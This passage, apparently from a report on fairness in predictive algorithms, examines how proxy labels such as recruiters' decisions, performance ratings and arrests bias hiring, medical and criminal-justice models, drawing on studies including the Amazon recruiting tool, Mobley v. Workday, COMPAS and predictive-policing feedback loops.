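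Isley and colleagues found the same pattern in the admissions data. With the admissions staff, they drew up 396 features covering what the officers cared about, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on them. A model that used both these features and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than one that used the 396 features alone, but it predicted the original scores less accurately. The test somewhat favoured the 396 features, because staff at the same programme had produced the original scores. The 396 features gave only partial protection against a bias the researchers created in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. A model using them alone still scored male and female versions of an application alike, and it admitted a more gender-balanced class than a model built on the embeddings.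 But an applicant's degree subject was one of the features, so the model could learn that bias directly, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

### Correcting the label's error instead

Leaving neighbourhood out of the arrest model also discards information. Neighbourhood helps to estimate how many offences a person with a given arrest record has committed, and a model trained on actual behaviour would give heavy policing a small negative weight. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose keeping the feature and modelling the errors in the proxy label.

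Their model treats behaviour as unknown. It has one equation for how neighbourhood affects behaviour and another for how behaviour and neighbourhood together produce arrests. The researcher supplies a *prior*, a range of plausible values, for each unknown number, and the computer combines the priors with the records to estimate each person's behaviour. In the artificial arrest example, this model had smaller errors than both the simple and the complex model at every value of β. It did about as well as a model trained on actual behaviour.

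But the researchers had centred their priors for β and γ on the correct values, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Arrest records can't supply those values, because they show only the total link between neighbourhood and arrests, α + βγ, and many combinations produce the same total. If γ is 0.4, for instance, a total of 0.4 could mean that α is 0.4 and β is 0, so neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, or that α is 0.32 and β is 0.2. When Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately used wrong values of β, the predictions became less accurate and were again too high in some neighbourhoods and too low in others.

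Diabetes is a more promising case, because blood tests can show how often doctors miss it. An earlier study estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses therefore underestimates the risk for both groups. Adding insurance status as an ordinary feature makes the underestimate worse for the uninsured, because more of their cases are missing from the records.

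Mikhaeil and colleagues instead assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and set the difference to match the 29% and 16%. They tested the resulting model on a national health survey that included blood sugar measurements. The model's risk estimates were closer to the actual rates for both groups than those of the two ordinary models. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.8% for each ordinary model to 86.2%. A model trained on the blood test results reached 86.1%, so there was little room for further improvement.

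Modelling the error is better than dropping the feature when there is outside evidence about how the error arises, as there was for diabetes. Crime has no equivalent of the blood test, but modelling the error can still show how much the predictions change under different assumptions, which an ordinary model trained on arrests would not reveal.

### When including race helps

Insurance status was useful because the label was less reliable for uninsured people. Race can be useful in the same way when a feature is less reliable for one racial group.

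Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a family history of a cancer. Those 100 have a 10% risk of the cancer, and everyone else has a 1% risk. Doctors have recorded 90 of the family histories in group A and only 30 in group B. The people with no recorded history then have an average risk of 1.1% in group A and 1.6% in group B, because more of them in group B do have a family history. A model that can't distinguish the groups will predict a 1.4% risk for all of them, which is too low for group B.

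Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found signs of this in data on 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than White participants, yet fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2% versus 4.4%). A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but was not associated with any difference in odds among Black participants.

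The researchers compared a model without race to one that included it and let the weight on family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race reduced both errors and, in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, raised the percentage who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. But it hardly improved the ranking of people within each racial group. Some of the change was also unrelated to family history. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants, which probably also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment.

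The benefits were more mixed in a study of 4,230 patients in California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. Without race and ethnicity, the model overestimated the risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Adding race and ethnicity removed most of this error. At a 5% risk cutoff, it also reduced the share of recurrences the model missed among Asian and Pacific Islander patients from 10.0% to 1.6%, but their false positive rate rose from 64.4% to 81.9%. Among White patients, the share of missed recurrences rose from 3.1% to 7.9%.

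Khor and colleagues also let the weight on every feature differ by race and ethnicity. The resulting model ranked patients less well overall, and the decline was greatest for the minority groups. The data included only 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients, too few to estimate a full set of separate weights reliably.

An adjustment for race can also do direct harm. For years, a standard equation for kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. The evidence is disputed. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which the equation underestimated Black patients' kidney function after race was removed.

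Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the label is biased, as cost was in the hospital data. For example, managers at the employer in the first section gave high ratings to 90% of the men who did well but only 70% of the women who did. If half the men and half the women in a group of applicants with similar files would do well, a model that includes sex will give the men a 48% chance of a high rating and the women 38%. If the model leaves out sex and nothing else reveals it, everyone will get the same score. But an employer that knew the managers' error rates could use sex to convert both scores back to the correct 50%. It would then treat the same score differently for men and women, which also raises a legal question.

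## Do past hires and ratings show who would do a job well?

Real employers seldom know how often their managers misjudge people, so they can't correct the ratings to show how well people worked. But they can choose which outcome to predict. A firm usually has records of several outcomes, each of which misses some aspects of good work and is affected by other factors.

| Label | What it leaves out | What else affects it |
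|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the applications | How the person would work | Recruiters' tastes, haste and prejudices |
| Passed the interviews | How the person works over months on real tasks | Skill at interviews, resemblance to the interviewers |
| Supervisor's rating | Work the supervisor doesn't see | The supervisor's prejudices, and who gets the best assignments |
| Sales | Training newcomers, keeping customers | Territory, and whom customers like to buy from |
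| Length of stay | How well the person worked | Commute, health, better offers, treatment by colleagues |

Performance ratings measure work more directly than hiring decisions do, but they cover fewer people. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a large American company that received 48,719 applications in 2016 and 2017. The company had a recruiter's decision for every application, interview results for 2,617 and performance ratings for 296. A developer there could easily predict recruiters' decisions but had little data for predicting job performance.

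Recruiters' decisions are the least informative of these labels. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. In a second study they cite, recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. They also cite a large experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) that found discrimination against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries.

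Interviewers learn more about each person, but they have more room for personal preference. At the company in the study, future colleagues graded candidates on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit", then voted on whether to make an offer. Supervisors see people at work for even longer, but Benson and colleagues (2021) found that managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men. A model trained on ratings of potential would repeat that error, even if those managers judged women's current work fairly.

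Sales are less open to opinion, but they need to be compared with what others have sold in the same territory. Suppose one person sells $600,000 a year in a territory where predecessors averaged $600,000, and another sells $450,000 where they averaged $300,000. The first person has higher raw sales, but the second beat the territory's past average by 50%. If managers give men the richer territories, a model trained on raw sales will favour men.

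### Commuting distance and length of stay

Length of stay is easy to record, and turnover is expensive. But commuting distance, a predictor of turnover that Evolv chose not to use, is closely related to race.

Using such a feature can turn a small difference between groups into a much larger difference in hiring. Suppose that, whatever their race, 60% of applicants who live near the workplace would stay for a year, compared with 40% of those who live far away. If 70% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants live nearby, 54% of the White applicants and 46% of the Black applicants would stay. An employer that accepts only applicants with at least a 50% chance of staying, judged by where they live, will accept everyone who lives nearby and nobody else. It therefore accepts 70% of the White applicants and 30% of the Black applicants, so a difference of eight percentage points in staying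 becomes a difference of 40 points in hiring.

If an employer wants good workers and uses length of stay as a proxy, including commuting distance probably makes its predictions worse, because a long commute affects how long people stay more than how well they work. If the employer wants to reduce turnover, distance is useful information, and leaving it out gives up some accuracy for the sake of fairness.

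### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs had been sent over a ten-year period, mostly by men.

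By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common skills such as programming, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

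Dastin does not say which outcome the tool predicted, if any, though people often describe it as a model trained on past hires. The outcome matters because a shortage of women's CVs does not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women had applied, Amazon had hired 10% of each, and 200 of the women's CVs contained the word "women's". Amazon would have hired about 20 of those 200, also 10%, so a model that predicted hiring would have no basis for penalising the word. A model that scored CVs by their resemblance to those of past hires might still penalise it, because the word would appear in only 20 of 1,000 successful CVs. If Amazon had hired only 5% of the women, a model that predicted hiring would penalise the word too. Changing the scoring method would remove the penalty caused by scoring resemblance, but removing the penalty caused by unequal hiring rates would require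 a better label.

The report also does not establish how large the penalties were or whether any woman lost an interview because of them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### A model that also tries unfamiliar candidates

A model trained on past hires can also make poor predictions about some groups because its training data include too few of them. If it never recommends people from those groups, it will never get data on how they would have done. Li and colleagues tested a solution on all 88,666 applications the company received for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science from January 2016 to April 2019. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and about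 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

The researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. They trained both on people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They chose not to predict recruiters' decisions or count everyone else as a failure.

Each model then chose from the 39,947 people who applied from 2018 onwards, selecting as many as the recruiters had. The first was an ordinary supervised model that picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

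score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B.

B is larger for people whose features are unusual in the training data, because the model has less evidence about them. In a simplified case with 2,500 past interviews and a single yes-or-no feature, the bonus (1.96 × B) is about 0.39 for someone with a trait that only 25 of those people had, and 0.04 if half of them had it. After 75 more interviews with people who have the rare trait, their bonus falls to about 0.19. The score is roughly the highest plausible value for that applicant, so the method is called an upper confidence bound.

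After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated each model's training data with the results of the applicants it had chosen, then retrained the model. They could add results only for applicants the company had interviewed.

| | All applicants | Chosen by recruiters | Chosen by supervised model | Chosen by exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
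| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but they had opposite effects on the share of Black and Hispanic candidates. Models that predicted offers, accepted or not, produced a similar pattern.

The last row of the table is an estimate, because nobody knows how the applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues based it on interviewed applicants with similar features, which works only if recruiters weren't using information missing from the data to pick better candidates. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters had little useful information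 beyond the data, which is also a condition for the bias reversal described earlier.

The random assignment also allowed a test on people who were interviewed only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence that the models choose better people is weaker here. The supervised model's effect on diversity is clearer. Only 4.5% of the people it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those with low scores.

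The exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender as features, which may create legal problems. Without these features, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. When race was a feature, being Asian was a common trait that reduced an applicant's bonus, and removing it made many Asian applicants look more unusual.

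A quota was much less successful. When the researchers required the supervised model to choose groups in proportion to their share of applicants, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to timing, because the model had to fill the quota within every 100 applicants, even when stronger Black or Hispanic candidates applied a month later.

### What exploration cannot correct

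Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect who gets hired, and they interpret their results as improvements by the company's own standards. Exploration helps when a model has too little data about a group, but it can't correct interviewers who undervalue that group. Suppose 30% of Black applicants would do the job well but interviewers pass only 15%. An exploring model would interview more Black applicants at first, estimate the 15% pass rate more precisely, and then choose fewer of them as its exploration bonus shrank. At this company, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the model's choices showed no downward trend over 16 months, which suggests that interviewers passed enough of them to keep the model's predictions for them from falling.

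The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 hires. The hires recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating, while both models' scores had a weak positive relationship with it. But someone with an unimpressive CV who still got the job probably had other strengths, so this pattern could appear even if recruiters were good judges of the whole applicant pool. The ratings may also reflect the same biases as the interviewers' decisions.

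The comparison used old records, and the company never let either model choose whom to interview. Neither model clearly improved over the 16 months. In Li and colleagues' simulations where applicant quality changed over time, the exploring model learned about the changes more effectively. A live trial that followed people into the job would provide much stronger evidence than a higher interview pass rate.

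### Gaps in employment and the Workday case

Recruiters may mark applicants down for a gap in their work history, and a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. People have gaps for many reasons, including illness, childcare and redundancy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants have had a serious illness and 40 of those have a gap, as do 190 of the other 950. Only 17% of the people with gaps have been seriously ill, so a gap is a poor sign of serious illness. But an employer that rejects everyone with a gap will reject 80% of the people who have been seriously ill and 20% of the rest.

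A claim of this kind is part of *Mobley v. Workday*, a California lawsuit about software that many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected each time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the name of his college, Morehouse, could have indicated his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a disparate impact theory, under which a neutral practice may be unlawful because of its effects.

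In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint gave no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. HR Dive (2026) reported that the plaintiffs then alleged that Workday's tools used interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. On 22 June Lin let the amended claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she did so on procedural grounds, because the new allegations fell within the changes she had already allowed the plaintiffs to make. She did not decide whether the software penalises gaps in employment.

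Workday called the claims false and said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", in a Reuters story republished as Allwork.Space's *Landmark Workday Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination Can Proceed, Judge Rules* (2026). That would answer a claim that the software used disability directly, but not the claim about proxies, because a model can penalise employment gaps without any information about who has been ill.

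In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age discrimination claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing workforces. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that Workday disputes this.

Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed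 feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs say that in 2024 Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. So most people would report a rejection or silence from both kinds of employer, even if the software made their chances worse. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

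### Screeners that need no hiring history

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer has identified as necessary. An employer can now ask a language model to make this comparison without giving it records of past hires. This removes one source of bias, because the employer's former recruiters no longer supply the labels.

Other people's judgments can still affect the result. Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing and often on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the employer's job posting asks for five years of continuous experience, a model that follows the posting exactly will mark down people with gaps. An employer that adds descriptions of its best current staff to the instructions again makes the result depend partly on whom it hired in the past.

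The wording of the task probably matters too. In the admissions study by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, a model built on a language model's scores for 396 specific features treated male and female versions of an application alike, even though its training labels were biased. This favors asking specific questions about a candidate's experience over asking who is best. But the admissions officers' scores still determined how much each feature counted, so the method still depended on those labels.

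A shared screener also makes it more likely that every employer wrongly rejects the same applicant. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting an able applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in 1,000. If they all use the same model with the same instructions, the chance could be as high as one in two.

An employer can test a screener by changing the name on a CV and checking whether the score changes. This can reveal direct use of sex or race, but a screener that penalises gaps in employment could pass and still reject most people who have been ill. To find out whether high scores go to people who would do the job well, the employer needs to hire some low scorers and compare their work with that of high scorers. If it uses supervisors' ratings to measure good work, any bias in those ratings will affect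 the comparison, just as it would affect a model trained on them.

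## Is arrest a fair stand-in for offending?

A judge who releases a defendant usually learns of later crimes only if the police do. The tools that score defendants' risk also learn from police and court records. According to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, most tools used before trial predict a missed court date, a new arrest or a new arrest for a violent crime. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Other studies use reconviction instead.

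Unlike a missed court date, most offences appear on a person's record only if someone reports the crime or an officer sees it, and police then identify a suspect and make an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims said they had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. In the 16 states it covers, police made an arrest for about half of the simple assaults they knew of. If both figures applied to the same assaults, about one in five would lead to an arrest.

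Small differences in the chance of arrest add up over repeated offences. Someone who commits five assaults, each with a 20% chance of arrest, has a 67% chance of being arrested at least once. If the chance is 10% each time, that falls to 41%. Using reconviction instead of arrest excludes some people whom police arrested by mistake, but it still omits offences that police missed.

### Offences that police go looking for

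Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the number on record depends heavily on where officers look. According to figures in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Black people made up 29% of those arrested for drug offences but only an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. That is nearly three times as many arrests per user as among everyone else. The comparison is rough, because each user counts only once in the survey, while someone who sells drugs or uses them daily in public commits more offences that police can see. But police also arrest Black people for marijuana possession at about twice the rate of White people, although both groups are equally likely to use it.

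Traffic offences have the same problem, since officers find them by patrolling and stopping cars. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which members of racial minorities faced a higher risk of arrest for both drug and traffic offences.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They built an artificial population with the same make-up as the city's, then used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them.

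Critics pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Drug crime is surely spread less evenly than users' homes, but drug use would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

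### The case for counting only violence

Some researchers avoid these problems by testing risk tools only against arrests for violent crime. *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism* did this for 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision. Beck and Blumstein argued in 2018 that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits it.

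People who consider arrests a fair stand-in for violent offending make three main arguments. First, police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for robbery than for marijuana possession. Second, several studies of violent crimes known to police found that officers arrested Black offenders less often than White ones. Third, the racial make-up of people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, found that Black people were 13% of the US population and 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes. They were 29% of violent offenders in the national victim survey, according to the same Bureau of Justice Statistics figures in Law Officer's *Department of Justice Data on Violent Crime and Race*.

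Most of the over-representation of Black people in arrests also appears in victims' accounts, which don't depend on the police. But Black people make up 33% of arrests and 29% of the offenders victims describe, which, taken at face value, would mean about 20% more arrests per offender among Black people than among others. A rough match in national totals could also hide large errors that cancel out.

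### Arrest rates in 16 states

Fogliato and colleagues looked for such errors in records of individual incidents that police sent to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. They used data from the 16 states whose police submitted all their crime data in this form in 2014, and kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. That left about 3.5 million incidents, three-quarters of them simple assaults. They checked whether police had made an arrest in each incident.

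| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| All | 56% | 42% | – |

Police arrested White offenders more often than Black offenders for every offence, though the gaps for rape and murder were small. The last column is smaller than the overall gap because Black and White offenders tended to be in states with different arrest rates. Police made an arrest for 82% of simple assaults in Vermont and less than 35% in Arkansas.

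The same thing happened within states. Tennessee had a gap of 20 points for simple assault. Police made an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% of cases in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. In each area, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one. If every Memphis case had a 26% chance of arrest and every other case in the state had a 54% chance, whatever the offender's race, police would arrest 53% of White offenders and 40% of Black ones. Location would account for 13 of the 20 points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

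Location doesn't fully explain the gap. South Carolina had a 10-point gap even though its cities had much the same arrest rates as the areas around them. In most states, police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may trust and help the police less. Agencies may also record crimes differently. The data can't separate these explanations.

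Among incidents with similar circumstances, such as the use of a weapon and whether the victim knew the offender, White robbery offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest than Black robbery offenders. The difference shrank to 3 or 4% for assaults, and there was no clear difference for rape and murder. But these estimates depended on which incidents were included. White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore can't correct the records by multiplying every Black or White person's arrests by one number.

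### Errors in either direction

A tool trained on these arrests would underestimate the risk of violence in Memphis compared with Nashville, and so underestimate it for many Black defendants. It would also underestimate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. A tool trained on drug arrests would probably overestimate the risk of drug offending for many Black defendants.

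Many tools count any new arrest, so the direction of their error depends on the mix of offences. Suppose a White group and a Black group behave identically. Each commits 100 simple assaults that police know of, which lead to 57 arrests in the White group and 43 in the Black group. Each also commits 500 drug offences, and police make an arrest for 1% of those by White people and 3% of those by Black people (invented rates, in line with the three-to-one ratio above). The White group then has 62 arrests and the Black group 58. If each group commits 2,000 drug offences instead, the totals are 77 and 103.

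The 16-state data leave out unreported crimes, and people tend to report crimes with Black victims more often. Since most violence is between people of the same race, this higher reporting may partly offset the lower arrest rates for Black offenders. It may also help explain why the victim survey and the incident records support different conclusions. Some police agencies sent incomplete data, and if any left out cases without an arrest, their arrest rates would look too high. The records count most Hispanic people as White and don't show which arrests were mistaken. They also don't identify individuals, so researchers can't use them to follow a person from one offence to the next, as a risk tool would need to.

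### What the COMPAS dispute was about

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend by ProPublica's measure, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as White people. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, and some independent researchers replied that the scores predicted re-arrest about equally well for both groups.

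A high-risk rating can carry the same chance of re-arrest in two groups even when people who avoid re-arrest are more likely to have been rated high risk in one group than in the other. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, in each of which police re-arrest 60% of those rated high risk and 30% of those rated low risk. The ratings mean the same thing in both groups. But if the tool rates 600 people in group A and 300 in group B as high risk, then 46% of the people in group A who avoid re-arrest had a high-risk rating (240 of 520), compared with 20% in group B (120 of 610). Chouldechova (2016) noted in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when researchers applied the usual standards of psychological testing to COMPAS and a similar tool, they found signs of bias by gender but not by race. Those standards test whether a score predicts the same outcome in each group, whereas ProPublica compared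 the groups' error rates.

Neither side had a record of who had actually reoffended. ProPublica counted new arrests instead, and chose a two-year period because Northpointe's guide for practitioners used one. This made the comparison fair to the company, but both sides were still arguing about how well COMPAS predicted arrests rather than reoffending. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) questioned whether a tool could predict re-arrest without bias. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, a tool that predicts arrests equally well across groups will not predict offending equally well.

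### Patrols that create their own evidence

Risk tools mostly learn from past arrests. Predictive policing software can also influence where future arrests happen. It forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find there go into the data for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac tested this with an algorithm published by PredPol, a large supplier of such software. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the algorithm's forecast for its area. They ran it on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The forecasts for targeted areas moved further and further above those for the rest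 of the city.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with a simple model. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. An officer who finds a crime adds a ball of the same colour, but nobody learns anything that day about the other area.

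If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of the balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, they should spend about 52% of their time in B to patrol in proportion to crime. Instead, B gains balls slightly faster, which brings more visits and more balls, until officers go almost exclusively to B.

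Ensign and colleagues repeated this with the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, police should have spent 56.7% of their time in the first area, but the urn model sent them there all the time. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's equations give about 60% for the first area, much closer to the right answer. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crimes at the true rate.

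Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. Suppose police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each, so they record nine crimes in A and one in B. If they discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, an average of 0.9 remain for each. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the correct split, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if the rates at which officers notice crime or residents report it differ between places.

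A forecast about a person can also affect the records. Chicago's police kept a list of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in gun violence, as attackers or victims. In late 2013 a commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no violent record, to warn him not to commit further crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study finding that the list predicted arrests rather than involvement in shootings, allegedly because officers used it as an informal list of suspects.

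### Replies and a trial in Los Angeles

PredPol told The Markup (2021) that its algorithm used no data on race. The company's defenders objected that the algorithm didn't forecast drug crime and that it used crime reports, not just arrests. Lum answered in the FAQ that the Oakland data were crime reports too, including some without an arrest, and that drug crime was useful to study because health surveys provide an independent check. Lum's answers support the general warning about police records, but they don't show that PredPol had the same effect on its customers' patrols.

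*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, forecast by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. Both aimed to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but so was recorded crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

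The trial is good evidence that this software did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either was fair, since the comparison would not reveal a bias common to both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and say there might be reason for pessimism if software used arrests or crimes that leave more to officers' discretion. They also had no data on stops that didn't lead to an arrest. Because the two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions, any gradual distortion of the crime records could have affected both. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* adds that several researchers on the 2015 study that first reported the software's trials had a financial stake in PredPol.

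Victims' reports aren't a neutral measure either, because people in some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than people in others. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* argues that training on these reports doesn't seem to make the software less biased. Using victims' reports still limits the feedback from patrols, as the urn model shows.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Critics of fairness rules say that making a risk tool treat racial groups more equally reduces its accuracy, so judges will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics overstate this danger because they measure accuracy against arrests. If police arrest Black people too often relative to their offending, a rule that lowers their scores may make the tool worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. The two argue that if the rule corrects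 for no more than the actual bias in arrests, it does not make the public less safe.

The logic is sound, and it matches the earlier finding that adding neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of behaviour. The paper's experiment is less persuasive. It compares models trained on the Broward County data with and without fairness constraints. One constraint was meant to equalise the share of each group rated low risk, and the other to bring error rates closer together. The percentages below come from the paper's published counts for 1,244 people.

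| Model | Black people rated low risk | Others rated low risk | Correct about re-arrest | Re-arrested people rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, no constraint | 65% | 87% | 74% | 48% |
| First run, equal low-risk ratings | 98% | 99% | 66% | 5% |
| Second run, no constraint | 52% | 78% | 77% | 66% |
| Second run, closer error rates | 75% | 90% | 76% | 41% |

The first constraint made the groups equal by rating almost everyone low risk. Rating everyone low risk would have been right about 65% of the time, so this model was nearly useless for telling people apart, and a better label is unlikely to fix that. The second constraint worked much better. Among people who avoided re-arrest, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the model also missed more of the people whom police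 re-arrested. Whether that made the public less safe depends on what those people had done, which the data don't show.

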